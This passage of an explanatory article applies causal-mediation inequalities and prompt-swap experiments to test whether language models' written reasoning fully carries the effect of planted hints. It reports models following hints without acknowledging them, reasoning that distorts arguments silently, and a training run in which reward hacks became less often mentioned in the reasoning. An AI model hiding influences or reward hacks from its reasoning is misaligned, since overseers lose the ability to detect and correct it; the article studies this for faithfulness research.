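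Young doesn't run the test, but the published counts are nearly enough to do so. Each hint type has 5,976 hinted runs, from 498 questions and 12 models. The study labels acknowledgement in two ways. Its main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A separate pipeline first searched for telltale phrases, such as a statement that a professor believes something, and sent only the unmatched cases to a panel of three other models. The shares below are Young's counts divided by the number of hinted runs.

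| Hint | Changed to the hinted option | Acknowledgement rate (Sonnet) | Changed without acknowledgement (Sonnet) | Changed without acknowledgement (pipeline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 10.9% | 35.5% | 7.0% | 3.4% |
| A professor's opinion | 34.0% | 53.9% | 15.7% | 0.9% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 25.6% | 69.9% | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| Answer expected by the grading system | 47.3% | 77.7% | 10.6% | 9.2% |
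| Answer key obtained without authorisation | 54.1% | 79.4% | 11.1% | 6.3% |

The right-hand side of the inequality is how often the models chose the hinted option when there was no hint. Young doesn't report this rate, but it should be about 6.7%, because the models averaged about 80% accuracy without hints and the hint pointed to one of the three wrong options at random. The last two columns understate the left-hand side because they leave out cases where a model chose the hinted option both with and without the hint, so any value in them clearly above 6.7% is a violation.

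By Sonnet's labels, the professor's opinion produces the largest one, at least 9 points. The hint about an earlier answer has the lowest acknowledgement rate of the five, but it barely reaches the threshold because it seldom changed the answer. The unauthorised answer key has the highest acknowledgement rate and still exceeds the threshold by more than 4 points. Ranking the hints by acknowledgement rate would therefore give nearly the opposite impression.

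With the pipeline's labels, the violation for the professor hint almost disappears. Hinted answers without a mention could then make up at most 7.6% of runs, which is the 0.9% in the table plus the 6.7% in which the model might have chosen the option anyway. The results probably differ because the two methods record different features. Models often brought up the professor without making their argument depend on the professor's opinion, so M was 1 for the phrase search and 0 for Sonnet. "Mentions the hint" and "relies openly on the hint" are therefore separate candidate channels, and each needs its own test. Only the grading-system hint clearly exceeds the threshold under both labellings.

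These figures are rough because they pool 12 models and leave out sampling error. Young also cut the reasoning to 4,000 characters (about 1,000 tokens of English) before showing it to the panel, while the models' median reasoning length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens. If a model mentioned the hint only after the cut and the phrase search missed it, the mention would count as an omission and inflate the violation. The phrase search can also cause errors in the other direction by matching ordinary text about experts or answer keys. A researcher could measure how often this happens by applying the same labeling procedure to reasoning written without any hint, where every match is a mistake.

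The inequality can be checked in a case where the proposed channel is impossible. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, told models that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option, let them answer, and only then asked them to explain the answer. An explanation that comes after the answer cannot have caused it. Three models picked the named option about 22% of the time without the expert's opinion, and the rate rose by 64 to 68 percentage points with it. The explanations credited the expert in at most 6.4% of items for any model tested. So in roughly 80% of items, the model gave the named answer without crediting the expert. The inequality allows only about 22%, so the test correctly rejects the claim that crediting the expert is the only channel.

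### Hints in models of 2026

The hints in these studies are blunt. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using tools such as search or email, is more likely to pick up a suggestion from something it reads while working. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested this on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. Their hints concerned the user's leanings, such as liberal or conservative. The information appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, and was either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer from raw material such as emails.

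Gema and colleagues consider a mention too weak a criterion, because reasoning can mention the user's politics once and then argue for the matching side throughout without stating any decision to tailor the answer. They therefore set M to 1 only if the reasoning states an intention to tailor. They report the unverbalised adoption rate, which is the share of runs with a hint in which the answer takes the preferred side but the reasoning states no such intention. For all 15 models, this rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the hint came through a tool than when an identically worded hint was in the user's message.

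They also told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source. This narrowed the difference on seven models. On four of them, though, it narrowed mostly because the models more often adopted hints in the user's message without mentioning them, which is no improvement for someone reading the reasoning.

The unverbalised adoption rate resembles the left-hand side of the inequality, but the study has no matching right-hand side. Each scenario appears once with each of two opposing preferences, so a model that ignored the hint and always took one of the two sides would match the stated preference half the time. The model's answers matched it in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on how the hint was given. Gema and colleagues use the model's answers without the hint to select runs, keeping a run only if the model took a side with the hint and took neither side without it.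 This makes it more plausible that the hint mattered in the runs they keep, but selecting runs by their answers undoes the comparability that random assignment provides. The test would require all the runs, including those where the model took a side without the hint.

### Changing how often models mention the hint

If a hint affects the answer by being mentioned in the reasoning, making models mention it more often should also change their answers. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports such an experiment on GPQA questions, using steering (adding a direction to the model's activations) to make models acknowledge hints. In Gemma-3 12B, the acknowledgement rate rose from 0.47 to 0.54, while use of the hint barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.70. Hidden use, in which the model follows the hint without acknowledging it, fell from 0.48 to 0.42.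 There is thus little sign that acknowledging the hint affected the answer. However, the increase in acknowledgement was small, and steering may have changed more than the mentions.

Google saw mentions become rarer instead (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). To estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run for reward hacks, which are solutions that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

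Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were openly discussed. At the end there would be 126, of which 46 were silent and 80 openly discussed. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled while open ones fell by about a tenth, so someone who judged the training by the reasoning alone would have concluded that reward hacking was declining.

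Models often change during training for many reasons, so a trend within one run is weak evidence about its cause. But in a comparable run after Google had hidden the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the original run. The original run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

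This was not a hint experiment, because nobody randomly assigned the opportunity for reward hacks. But the same pressure, if it removed mentions of the hint, would make the hint test more likely to reject the hypothesis that mentioning the hint is the only channel. In the first illustration, 15% of runs chose the hinted option and mentioned the hint. If training removed the mention from 10 of those 15 percentage points without changing the answers, hinted answers without a mention would rise from 35% to 45% of runs, and the violation would rise from 25 points to 35. The acknowledgement rate would also fall, but that would not show whether the hint had become more influential or was only mentioned less often.

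### What a rejection means

Independence and monotonicity are secure in this experiment, apart from labelling errors, so a violation of the inequality shows that the hint changed some answers in runs that never mentioned it. Mentioning the hint is then not the only channel, and anyone who checks a model by searching its reasoning for signs of outside influence will miss some of the influenced answers.

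A hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions it. Suppose the professor favours C, and the reasoning doesn't refer to the professor but contains a bad argument for C that the model would not otherwise have made. The answer may then follow entirely from that argument. Because M is 0 in this run, the test treats the hint's effect as direct, even though it came through the text. Other experiments measure how much of a hint's effect takes this route.

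Turpin's results with reordered options suggest that this channel is common, since the reasoning in those cases argued for the biased answer. In the discussion below the forum post, Turpin adds that the decisive mistake often came near the end, after otherwise normal working. This may be because the model leaned towards the biased option early on but distorted its argument only near the conclusion. The distorted argument might have caused the answer, or the early leaning might have produced both.

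A researcher could capture such arguments with a different feature, for example by setting M to 1 whenever the reasoning argues for C. But a model can argue for C without any hint, so M is no longer always 0 under the original prompt. Some runs might argue for C only when the hint is absent, perhaps because the model responds to the hint by looking for reasons to disagree with the professor. Monotonicity is therefore no longer guaranteed, and the researcher has to defend it as an assumption.

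## Counting the complete text as the channel, and reasoning in a fixed format

If M is the complete text of the reasoning, the inequalities can no longer contradict full mediation. This choice does include everything that a single feature would leave out. A bad argument for option C, for example, would count as part of the channel whether or not it mentioned the professor. Full mediation would also mean what a reader of the reasoning wants it to mean, that the prompt makes no further difference once every word is fixed.

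A model rarely writes the same thousand words twice from the same prompt, and almost never from two different prompts. Every run therefore counts as moved, and the test has no unmoved runs to use.

### Why the full text always passes

The proof takes three lines from the general condition that Kwon and Roth derived for mediators with several values. Suppose that no text seen under the altered prompt ever occurs under the original one, so that P(M=m | D=0) = 0 for each such text m. Then, for any set A of answers:

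1. Δ_m(A) = P(Y in A, M=m | D=1) − 0 ≤ P(M=m | D=1).
2. No run has text m under both prompts, so θ_mm = 0 and Σ_{l≠m} θ_lm = P(M=m | D=1).
3. Therefore max_A Δ_m(A) ≤ Σ_{l≠m} θ_lm, whatever the model answered.

For texts that occur only under the original prompt, Δ_m(A) is never positive, so the condition holds there too. Since the condition is sharp, some possible model satisfies full mediation and fits the data exactly. This model could look up its answer in a table that lists an answer for each text. Each text occurs under only one prompt, so the table can reproduce any difference between the prompts.

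Ordinary sampling gives every text some probability under every prompt, however small, but the conclusion still holds. Without a restriction on how runs may move between texts when the prompt changes, the test cannot detect another route from input to answer unless a single text has probabilities under the two prompts that add up to more than 1. Otherwise, the texts from the two prompts can always be paired so that no run keeps its text. Long texts fall far below this threshold. If a model chose each of 1,000 tokens with probability 0.9, the whole text would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. More runs would not help, because the true probabilities are too small.

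Bonet, in *Instrumentality Tests Revisited* (2001; online 2013), calculated how much the assumptions rule out as the mediator gains possible values. With two prompts, a yes/no answer and n possible texts, there are (2n)² simplest cases, in which each prompt always produces one particular text and one particular answer. Full mediation excludes only the 2n cases where both prompts give the same text but different answers. The excluded share is thus 1/(2n), which is a quarter for a yes/no feature and one in 2,000 for a thousand texts. Bonet took this to suggest that a mediator with infinitely many values is untestable. However, a text that occurred 90% of the time under both prompts would leave plenty to test, regardless of how many other texts were possible.

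### Continuous treatments in economics

Economists have the same difficulty with treatments such as income or the dose of a drug, which can take any value in a range. Pearl, in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (1995; online 2013), conjectured that for a continuous treatment, any data could have come from a valid instrument. A construction in the paper, which Pearl credits to Steffen Lauritzen, shows why. Each unit starts with a random number between 0 and 1. Its treatment is the part after the decimal point once 0 or 0.5 has been added, depending on the instrument. Adding 0.5 changes every unit's treatment, for example from 0.2 to 0.7 or from 0.9 to 0.4, but leaves the overall distribution of the treatment the same.

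In such a population, a unit's random number and its treatment together determine the value of the instrument, so one can redescribe any direct effect of the instrument as an effect of the treatment that differs from unit to unit. The same is true of long reasoning. Even if adding a professor's opinion left the frequency of every text unchanged, the data would not rule out that it had changed the text of every run.

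Gunsilius (2019), in *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables*, proved the conjecture for treatments where no single value has positive probability. The proof builds a pairing like Lauritzen's for any such distribution by repeatedly halving the population and swapping the halves. No test can therefore do better than chance. A test that wrongly rejects valid instruments 5% of the time will reject invalid ones at most 5% of the time, even with infinite data. Text is discrete, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the three-line proof gives the corresponding result.

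The pairings in Gunsilius's proof are highly irregular, and modest assumptions are enough to exclude them. If the treatment responds continuously to the instrument and the outcome responds continuously to the treatment, then a jump in either one after a slight change in the instrument would be evidence against the instrument. Assuming that the responses all go in one direction also restores some testable implications. But Gunsilius expects practical tests based on such weak assumptions to have little power.

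### What a coarse feature leaves out

A coarse feature gives the test more power because many runs share the same value under both prompts, but a rejection may then be due to wording the feature does not record, such as the bad argument for C. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* suggests that this is common. In some models, more than half of the reasoning flagged as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful on other measures. Larger budgets for generating reasoning also raised the rate at which models mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings, so whether a run counts as "not mentioning the hint" depends partly on the budget.

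The same problem arises in economic studies of schooling. A researcher may reduce years of education to whether someone completed 16 years, roughly a four-year college degree. If the instrument persuades some people to complete 14 years instead of 12, their wages may rise although their recorded treatment has not changed, so the instrument appears to affect wages directly. *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2020) uses a schooling example to show that such coarsening can undermine a valid instrument, and recommends testing the treatment in its original form if that is the treatment of interest. For written reasoning, the original form is the complete text, and using it makes the test empty again.

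Recording more detail about the reasoning can make a violation disappear. In the invented example of the professor's hint, 35% of hinted runs chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint, 25 points more than full mediation allowed. Suppose the model always chose the option its reasoning had argued for. If M records that option as well as whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, the data satisfy the inequalities. The hint may have changed which option the reasoning argued for in the extra runs, and full mediation allows the answer to change when M does.

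Such a feature passes the test whenever the answer matches the argument, even if the argument was written to suit an answer already chosen. Once M determines the answer, two different answers never occur with the same M, so there is nothing to compare. A short feature that restates the conclusion is therefore as useless for the test as the full text.

### Grouping texts and limiting their movement

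Between these extremes, a researcher could sort the texts into groups by meaning, for example by the method used to solve the problem. Without restrictions on movement, a group can fail the test only if its frequencies under the two prompts sum to more than 100%. At most one group can meet this condition, because the frequencies of all the groups sum to 200% across the two prompts. If a question's solutions were sorted into twenty evenly sized groups, none could fail. The researcher should also fix the groups before looking at the answers, since groups chosen afterwards could be made to pass or fail.

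Grouping is harmless if the differences within a group don't affect the answer. *The impact of coarsening an exposure on partial identifiability* (2024) describes another condition under which an instrument stays valid. Its example merges the upper two levels of a three-level treatment. If the instrument never changes the ratio between those two levels among otherwise similar units, the merged treatment can still satisfy the exclusion restriction, even when the levels have different effects. For written reasoning, the altered prompt would have to leave the mix of texts within each group unchanged. A hint seems unlikely to meet this condition, because it may well work by changing which arguments the model puts forward.

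Kwon and Roth's relaxed version, which lets differences within a group affect up to a stated fraction of units, is more useful here. In the invented hint example, the answer changed in at least 31% of the never-mentioning runs. Anyone who attributes all of these changes to unrecorded wording has to accept that wording changed the answer that often. A critic who thinks wording could change the answer in at most 10% of these runs would still reject full mediation. The disagreement is then about how often wording changes the answer, which further experiments can help estimate.

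A continuity assumption would require similar texts to lead to similar answers. This is plausible for paraphrases but false in general, since inserting "not" or changing one digit can reverse a conclusion. A researcher would need a measure of similarity based on what matters to the model's answer, which is close to what the experiment is meant to find out. Gunsilius's continuity conditions also compare nearby values of the instrument, so two prompts would not be enough. The experimenter might instead use a series of prompts in which the professor's stated confidence rises in small steps.

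Kwon and Roth's framework also allows a limit on how far the prompt can move the text, by assuming that at most a given share of units have mediators that change by more than a given distance. For complete texts this assumption doesn't help by itself, because every run's text could still change a little. It helps when the texts are also sorted into groups that lie far apart. Suppose a model solves a geometry problem by one of three different methods, and at most 5% of runs switch methods when the prompt changes. If differences within a method don't matter and the prompt has no direct effect on the answer, the share of runs with any given method and answer can rise by at most 5 percentage points. A rise of 12 points in "solved by coordinates, answered C" would then imply a direct effect in at least 7% of all runs.

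With a language model, the experimenter can replay the same random numbers under both prompts and count the runs that switch methods, instead of guessing the 5%. The count depends on how the sampler uses those numbers.

### Rubrics, checklists and traces

Researchers can also restrict the format of the reasoning from the start, so that M has few possible values. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) studied models that fill in a fixed structure before giving a decision. They chose tasks where a known rule turns the structure into the correct decision, so when they edit the structure, they can use the rule to find the decision that should follow.

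They tested twelve open-weight models of 2024 and 2025, with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters, on four tasks:

- RiceChem has 1,233 student answers in college chemistry. The model marks six to eight rubric items true or false, and the grade is the number of true items.
- AVeriTeC has 178 factual claims. The model answers up to seven yes/no questions about each and then gives a verdict.
- TabFact has 1,252 statements about tables. The model writes a formal query and then states its result.
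- CRUXEval has 788 short computer programs. The model lists the variables at each step and then gives the output.

In one RiceChem case, a student explained why removing a fifth electron from silicon takes so much more energy than removing a fourth. The model marked seven of eight checklist items true and gave a grade of 7. Somov and colleagues changed one item to false, placed the edited checklist at the beginning of the model's reply and let the model fill in the grade. It wrote 6, as the rule requires. They introduced an error like this whenever the model's structure was correct, and replaced the structure with the correct one when it was wrong.

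The table gives the averages of the twelve models' published scores. An answer counts as consistent if it is what the rule yields for the structure in the model's context.

| Task | Consistent before the edit | Consistent after the edit | Consistent both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% |

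Somov and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first and last columns, which they interpret as a sign that models appear consistent but ignore edits. The gap exaggerates the problem because succeeding twice is harder than succeeding once. A model that made occasional arithmetic errors would show a gap even if it relied entirely on the structure. Comparing the first two columns is fairer, and by that measure consistency hardly fell on RiceChem and rose on TabFact, but dropped by about 15 points on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval.

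CRUXEval offers the clearest evidence of a route around the structure. One program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives 4 and then 8. If the researchers change the 4 to a 7, the answer that follows is 14, but the model still has the program and can compute 8 from it. A model that can do this without the trace has less need of it. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, was consistent 74% of the time before the edits and 17% afterwards. Llama-3.1 70B fell much less, from 60% to 47%.

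Models also tended to follow edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. Somov and colleagues conclude that disrupting an answer is easier than repairing it. But they could only correct structures a model had got wrong, and these presumably came from harder questions, which may explain part of the difference.

In a further experiment, eight models only had to pass the structure to a software tool, which applied the rule. The gap between the first and last columns then fell below 3 points in most cases. Somov and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to difficulty in applying the rule, but on CRUXEval they attribute it to models bypassing the trace. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the tool removes both the need for the model to calculate and its opportunity to bypass the trace. The tool is still attractive as an engineering measure,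 because it receives only what the model passes to it.

Telling models that the structure might have been altered and should take priority had mixed results. For Qwen-3 8B, the strongest wording raised the share of cases consistent both times from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but lowered it from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC. Training the same model to prefer answers that followed the edits brought that share to 73% on RiceChem. On AVeriTeC, the training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but left the share almost unchanged, at 29%.

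### Adding a second input

These experiments use the edit design, but testing the structure as the channel requires the input design, in which the model fills in the structure itself. Somov and colleagues did not randomly assign a second input, so nobody can run the test on their published figures. But their materials would suit it well, because eight true/false items allow at most 256 patterns and a small change to the input may leave the pattern unchanged in most runs.

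Suppose an experimenter adds a polite appeal for leniency to a student's answer and grades both versions many times. The numbers below are invented and cover only one pattern of marks, in which five items are marked true.

| Pattern and grade | No appeal | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| This pattern, grade 5 | 72% | 10% |
| This pattern, grade 6 | 8% | 60% |
| Any other pattern | 20% | 30% |

The pattern occurs in 80% of runs without the appeal and 70% with it, so at least 50% of runs must have it both times. Pearl's sum is 72% + 60% = 132%, so in at least 32% of runs the appeal raised the grade from 5 to 6 while every mark on the rubric stayed the same. A teacher reading the rubric in these runs would find nothing wrong with it, even though the grade was inflated.

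The inequalities don't use the grading rule. A model that always miscounted five true items as six would fail Somov and colleagues' consistency check but satisfy full mediation, because its grade would depend only on the rubric. A model that always applied the rule correctly would pass the inequalities, since the pattern of ticked boxes would determine the grade, even if the model had decided on the grade first and ticked the boxes to match. Editing the boxes is more informative in that case, because it doesn't change anything the model could have read beforehand.

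Somov and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely token, so each input gives one structure and one answer. If both versions of a student's answer led to the same rubric but different grades, that pair alone would refute full mediation for that student's answer, without statistics. With random sampling, the experimenter has to estimate frequencies instead.

The computation is manageable even with more than two versions of the input. In applying the method to a smoking-cessation trial, Kaido and Ponomarev needed up to 726 inequalities for a single hypothesis and listed them all within three seconds. The number of runs is a tighter constraint. If M is the number of true items, from 0 to 8, and the grade takes the same nine values, two inputs give 162 combinations. Getting fifteen runs of each would take 2,430 runs if they were spread evenly, and many more in practice because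 some combinations are rare. Using the count also assumes that the model's grade depends only on how many items are true, not on which ones. The grading rule works this way, but the model may not follow it.

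## Changing the prompt while the reasoning stays the same

The complete text of the reasoning passes the inequalities automatically because a long text almost never occurs under both prompts. With a language model, an experimenter can create the missing overlap by taking reasoning that the model wrote for one prompt, placing it after the other prompt and letting the model answer. The equivalent in Riyadh would have been to tell a man what his neighbours thought, and then make him choose between the gift card and the app as he would have without being told. No field experiment can do this, because nobody knows what a particular informed man would have chosen if he had not been told.

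For any text m, the experimenter can now compare Y(0,m) and Y(1,m), which full mediation requires to be equal. Anyone with access to the model's scores doesn't even need repeated samples, since one calculation gives the probability of every possible answer. Suppose that after a certain text the model chooses option C with probability 20% under the original prompt and 50% when the prompt adds that a professor favours C. In at least 30% of runs with that text, the answer must then depend on the prompt. In general, the smallest possible share is

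1 − Σ_y min{ P(Y(0,m)=y), P(Y(1,m)=y) }.

If the two sets of probabilities are identical, this share is zero, and replaying the same random numbers gives the same answer under both prompts. The probabilities will rarely be exactly equal in an ordinary model, because changing even one word of the prompt shifts the scores a little, so the size of the difference is what matters in practice.

### Natural direct and indirect effects

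Two averages summarise such comparisons. The natural direct effect is the average change in the answer when the prompt changes but the reasoning stays as the model wrote it for the original prompt:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))].

The natural indirect effect keeps the original prompt and substitutes the reasoning that the model wrote for the altered one:

NIE = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))].

Here E is the average over runs, and Y is 1 if the model chooses the hinted option and 0 otherwise. The effects are called "natural" because the model produces the reasoning under one of the two prompts, rather than the researcher writing it. Judea Pearl set out this analysis in 2001.

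The following invented figures show how often a model might choose the hinted option in each combination.

| Reasoning | Original prompt | Prompt with hint |
|---|---|---|
| Written without the hint | 10% | 25% |
| Written with the hint | 35% | 60% |

The hint raises the share from 10% to 60%, a total effect of 50 points. The direct effect is 15 points and the indirect effect is 25. The remaining 10 points arise because the hint has a larger direct effect, 25 points instead of 15, when the reasoning already leans towards the hinted option. A researcher could say that half of the total effect passes through the reasoning (25 of 50 points), or could subtract the direct effect from the total and say that 70% does (35 of 50). Reporting all four percentages avoids having to choose between these two figures.

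Full mediation would make the two columns identical. Opposite effects can cancel out in an average, so the researcher should also compute the difference for each text separately, in both rows.

### Written and inserted text

The swap would mislead if a model treated its own reasoning differently from the same words put there by someone else. For an ordinary autoregressive model, meaning one that computes each token from the tokens before it, this cannot happen when the tokens are identical. The argument has three steps:

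1. The scores for the next token are a fixed function of the tokens so far. The activations are intermediate results of that function and contain nothing else.
2. When the model has written the reasoning itself, the software usually keeps the activations from earlier steps. When a researcher inserts the reasoning, the software computes them afresh. Both procedures apply the same weights to the same tokens, so they give the same values apart from rounding.
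3. The sampler draws a new random number for every token. The draws that produced the reasoning are therefore independent of the draw that selects the answer.

It follows that

P(Y=y | X=x, S=s) = P(Y=y | X=x, do(S=s)),

where x is the complete prompt, s is the complete sequence of reasoning tokens, and do(S=s) means that the experimenter put the sequence there. "Complete" includes any system instructions and formatting markers, as well as the way the words divide into tokens. The equation also requires the same weights and sampling settings, and it fails if the researcher keeps or discards runs according to their answers. A model may react to inserted reasoning that looks unlike its own, but then the tokens differ from those it would have written.

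The equation holds even for a text that the model would almost never write after the given prompt. If the model did write it, its answers would have the same probabilities as in the swap. In medicine, by contrast, researchers who estimate natural effects have to make assumptions about combinations of treatment and mediator that never occur in the same patient.

One small project for auditing written reasoning with Bayesian statistics assumes instead that a hidden common cause is built in, because a single network produces both the reasoning and the answer. It reports with each estimate how strong this confounding would have to be to overturn the conclusion. The equation shows that the assumption is false when the researcher holds the complete prompt and the complete reasoning fixed. A common cause would have to vary between runs and affect both the reasoning and the answer. Nothing of that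 kind remains, because the network is the same in every run and its activations add no information beyond the tokens.

However, the premise is right in several common situations. Researchers often record only a feature of the reasoning, in which case the rest of the text can affect both that feature and the answer. In *Thought Branches*, for example, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked the model Qwen3-8B whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. For each résumé, they used a regression to predict the decision from the candidate's apparent group and from which of 16 kinds of sentence appeared in the reasoning. On average, the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men. This figure is not a natural indirect effect, because unrecorded parts of the text may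 have both encouraged certain sentences and influenced the decision. Macar and colleagues therefore use it only as an overall estimate, and measure the effects of sentences by having the model continue from different points.

Pooling questions also creates confounding. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 95% of the time and a hard one 40% of the time, whether or not its reasoning checks the result. If its reasoning includes a check in 90% of runs on the easy question but only 10% of runs on the hard one, and each question is run equally often, accuracy is 89.5% with a check and 45.5% without. The prompt is a common cause of checking and accuracy, so comparing runs of the same question removes the problem.

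Hidden or summarised reasoning is harder to hold fixed, because the researcher can't see the full text and many different texts can lead to the same summary. A sensitivity analysis like the auditing project's makes sense in that case.

### Two experiments of 2024

Researchers were swapping prompts and reasoning before anyone applied the method to silent hints. Paul, West and colleagues (2024) studied twelve models in *Making Reasoning Matter*. They had GPT-4 alter the questions in three collections and removed poor alterations by hand. For example, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became "Is Poseidon similar to the god Neptune?" Each version had its own reasoning. They then measured how far accuracy fell when they replaced only the question (the direct effect) or only the reasoning (the indirect effect). The table gives their results for two OpenAI models, in percentage points.

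| Task | ChatGPT, direct | ChatGPT, indirect | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 9.1 | 15.3 | 22.2 | 40.0 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1.0 | 56.3 | 30.0 | 21.0 |
| Causal understanding | 27.4 | 21.1 | 48.0 | 29.1 |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 differ most on arithmetic. Replacing the question while keeping the old reasoning hardly affected ChatGPT's accuracy, so it presumably kept giving the answer that the reasoning led to. GPT-4 responded more to a new question and less to new reasoning, perhaps because it could solve more of these problems without written reasoning.

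A large direct effect is hard to interpret in this design, because the altered question often has a different correct answer. If the question is about Neptune and the reasoning is about Vulcan, the answer can fit only one of them, and answering the question asked is sensible. The experiment shows which of two conflicting texts the answer follows. It doesn't show that the original question had an influence that the original reasoning left out.

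In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept the question and the reasoning the same and changed only the surrounding instruction. They either paraphrased it or added a statement such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer. If a model bases its answer only on its reasoning, neither change should affect the answer.

GPT-3.5 relied almost entirely on its written reasoning for GSM8K and hardly at all for sums of six- and nine-digit numbers. On the sums, paraphrasing the prompt lowered its accuracy from 78% to 53%, and the wrong suggestion lowered it to 23%. Even when the model was given the correct working, the suggestion lowered accuracy from 77% to 20%. Neither change had a noticeable effect on GSM8K, where accuracy stayed between 74% and 75% with the model's own reasoning and at 100% with the correct working. Random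 errors in the working barely affected accuracy on the sums but reduced it from 74% to 2% on GSM8K.

Bao and colleagues sorted 24 combinations of four models and six tasks by whether the instruction, the reasoning or both affected the answer. Only four combinations fitted the pattern of full mediation, in which the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning. In ten others, the instruction and the reasoning each affected the answer directly.

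Even four may be too many, because the classification treats a statistically insignificant effect as no effect. A 2.5-point fall in GPT-3.5's accuracy on the 204 questions of one logic collection counted as no effect, while a 1.7-point fall on 600 questions from another counted as an effect.

### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025), Zaman and Srivastava combined the swap with planted hints to find out how much of a hint's effect passes through reasoning that doesn't mention it. They used three kinds of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and black squares that marked the correct options in solved examples and the hinted option in the new question. Their first experiments covered three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and three collections of multi-step questions.

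The model gemma-3-4b often followed a hint without acknowledging it. On 2,376 questions from the ARC-Easy collection, the professor's opinion moved its answer to the hinted option 1,427 times, and the judge model found no acknowledgement in 1,181 of these cases. The metadata hint did so 2,282 times, with no acknowledgement found in 2,272. The black squares did so only 69 times, with no acknowledgement found in any.

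For silent reasoning, Zaman and Srivastava then computed the direct and indirect effects from the probability that the model assigned to the hinted option. The professor's opinion had an indirect effect clearly above zero in all nine combinations of small model and collection, so some of its influence came through the text. Which effect was larger depended on the model, with the direct effect larger for gemma-3-4b on two collections and the indirect effect larger for Llama-3-8B on two. It also depended on the hint, with the direct effect generally larger for metadata and the indirect effect generally larger for black squares.

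Zaman and Srivastava's examples show how a text can carry a hint without mentioning it. In one, the hinted reasoning stretched the meaning of "electrical path" to a physical path that must remain unobstructed, which suited the hinted answer. Hinted reasoning also sometimes skipped the steps that would have led to the model's original answer. Consistent with this, part of the indirect effect came from making the other options less likely.

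Metadata hints had a negative indirect effect on the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B in both collections tested. When the researchers moved its hinted reasoning to a prompt without the hint, the hinted option became less likely than it had been with the original reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the reasoning may suppress such hints. If so, any increase in the probability of the hinted answer had to come directly from the prompt, despite the opposite effect of the reasoning, and someone reading only the reasoning would have been misled about whether the hint made that answer more or less likely.

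These estimates apply only to reasoning texts that never mention the professor, not to all hinted runs. This selection helps with the prompt swap, because such reasoning still makes sense after a prompt without the professor.

Macar and colleagues examined where in the text the influence builds up. They chose 40 multiple-choice problems on which a professor's opinion raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 points in a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. For each problem, they picked one text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They cut the text off after each sentence in turn, placed the part before the cut after a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish the reasoning and answer 100 times.

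As Macar and colleagues included more of the hinted reasoning, the hinted answer usually became more frequent gradually, and no single sentence was decisive. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, also appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning than in unhinted reasoning. They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint slightly biases many choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider. A monitor that checks for a false statement might therefore find none.

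The pattern varies with the kind of misleading information. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) applied the method to 40 silent texts by the same model. Half were written in response to prompts containing a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and half in response to prompts that simply asserted that the wrong option was correct. The median text made the wrong answer more likely than not after 35% of its length with the fabricated claim, compared with 72% with the bare assertion.

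The early rise suggests that the false claim altered the argument long before the conclusion. Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that the late rise may partly reflect the ordinary tendency to commit to an answer near the end, which they could not rule out because they had no matched texts from runs without misleading information.

### When the inequalities are still useful

If a researcher can swap prompts, the swap is usually a better test than the inequalities. It can detect direct effects in runs whose reasoning changed, where the inequalities detect nothing. But it requires the full reasoning text and permission to insert it, and providers of the leading closed models withhold that text. The inequalities need only a randomly assigned prompt and a record of M and the answer.

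Unlike a regression on features of the text, they also remain valid when something unmeasured affects both M and the answer, as in the Saudi study.

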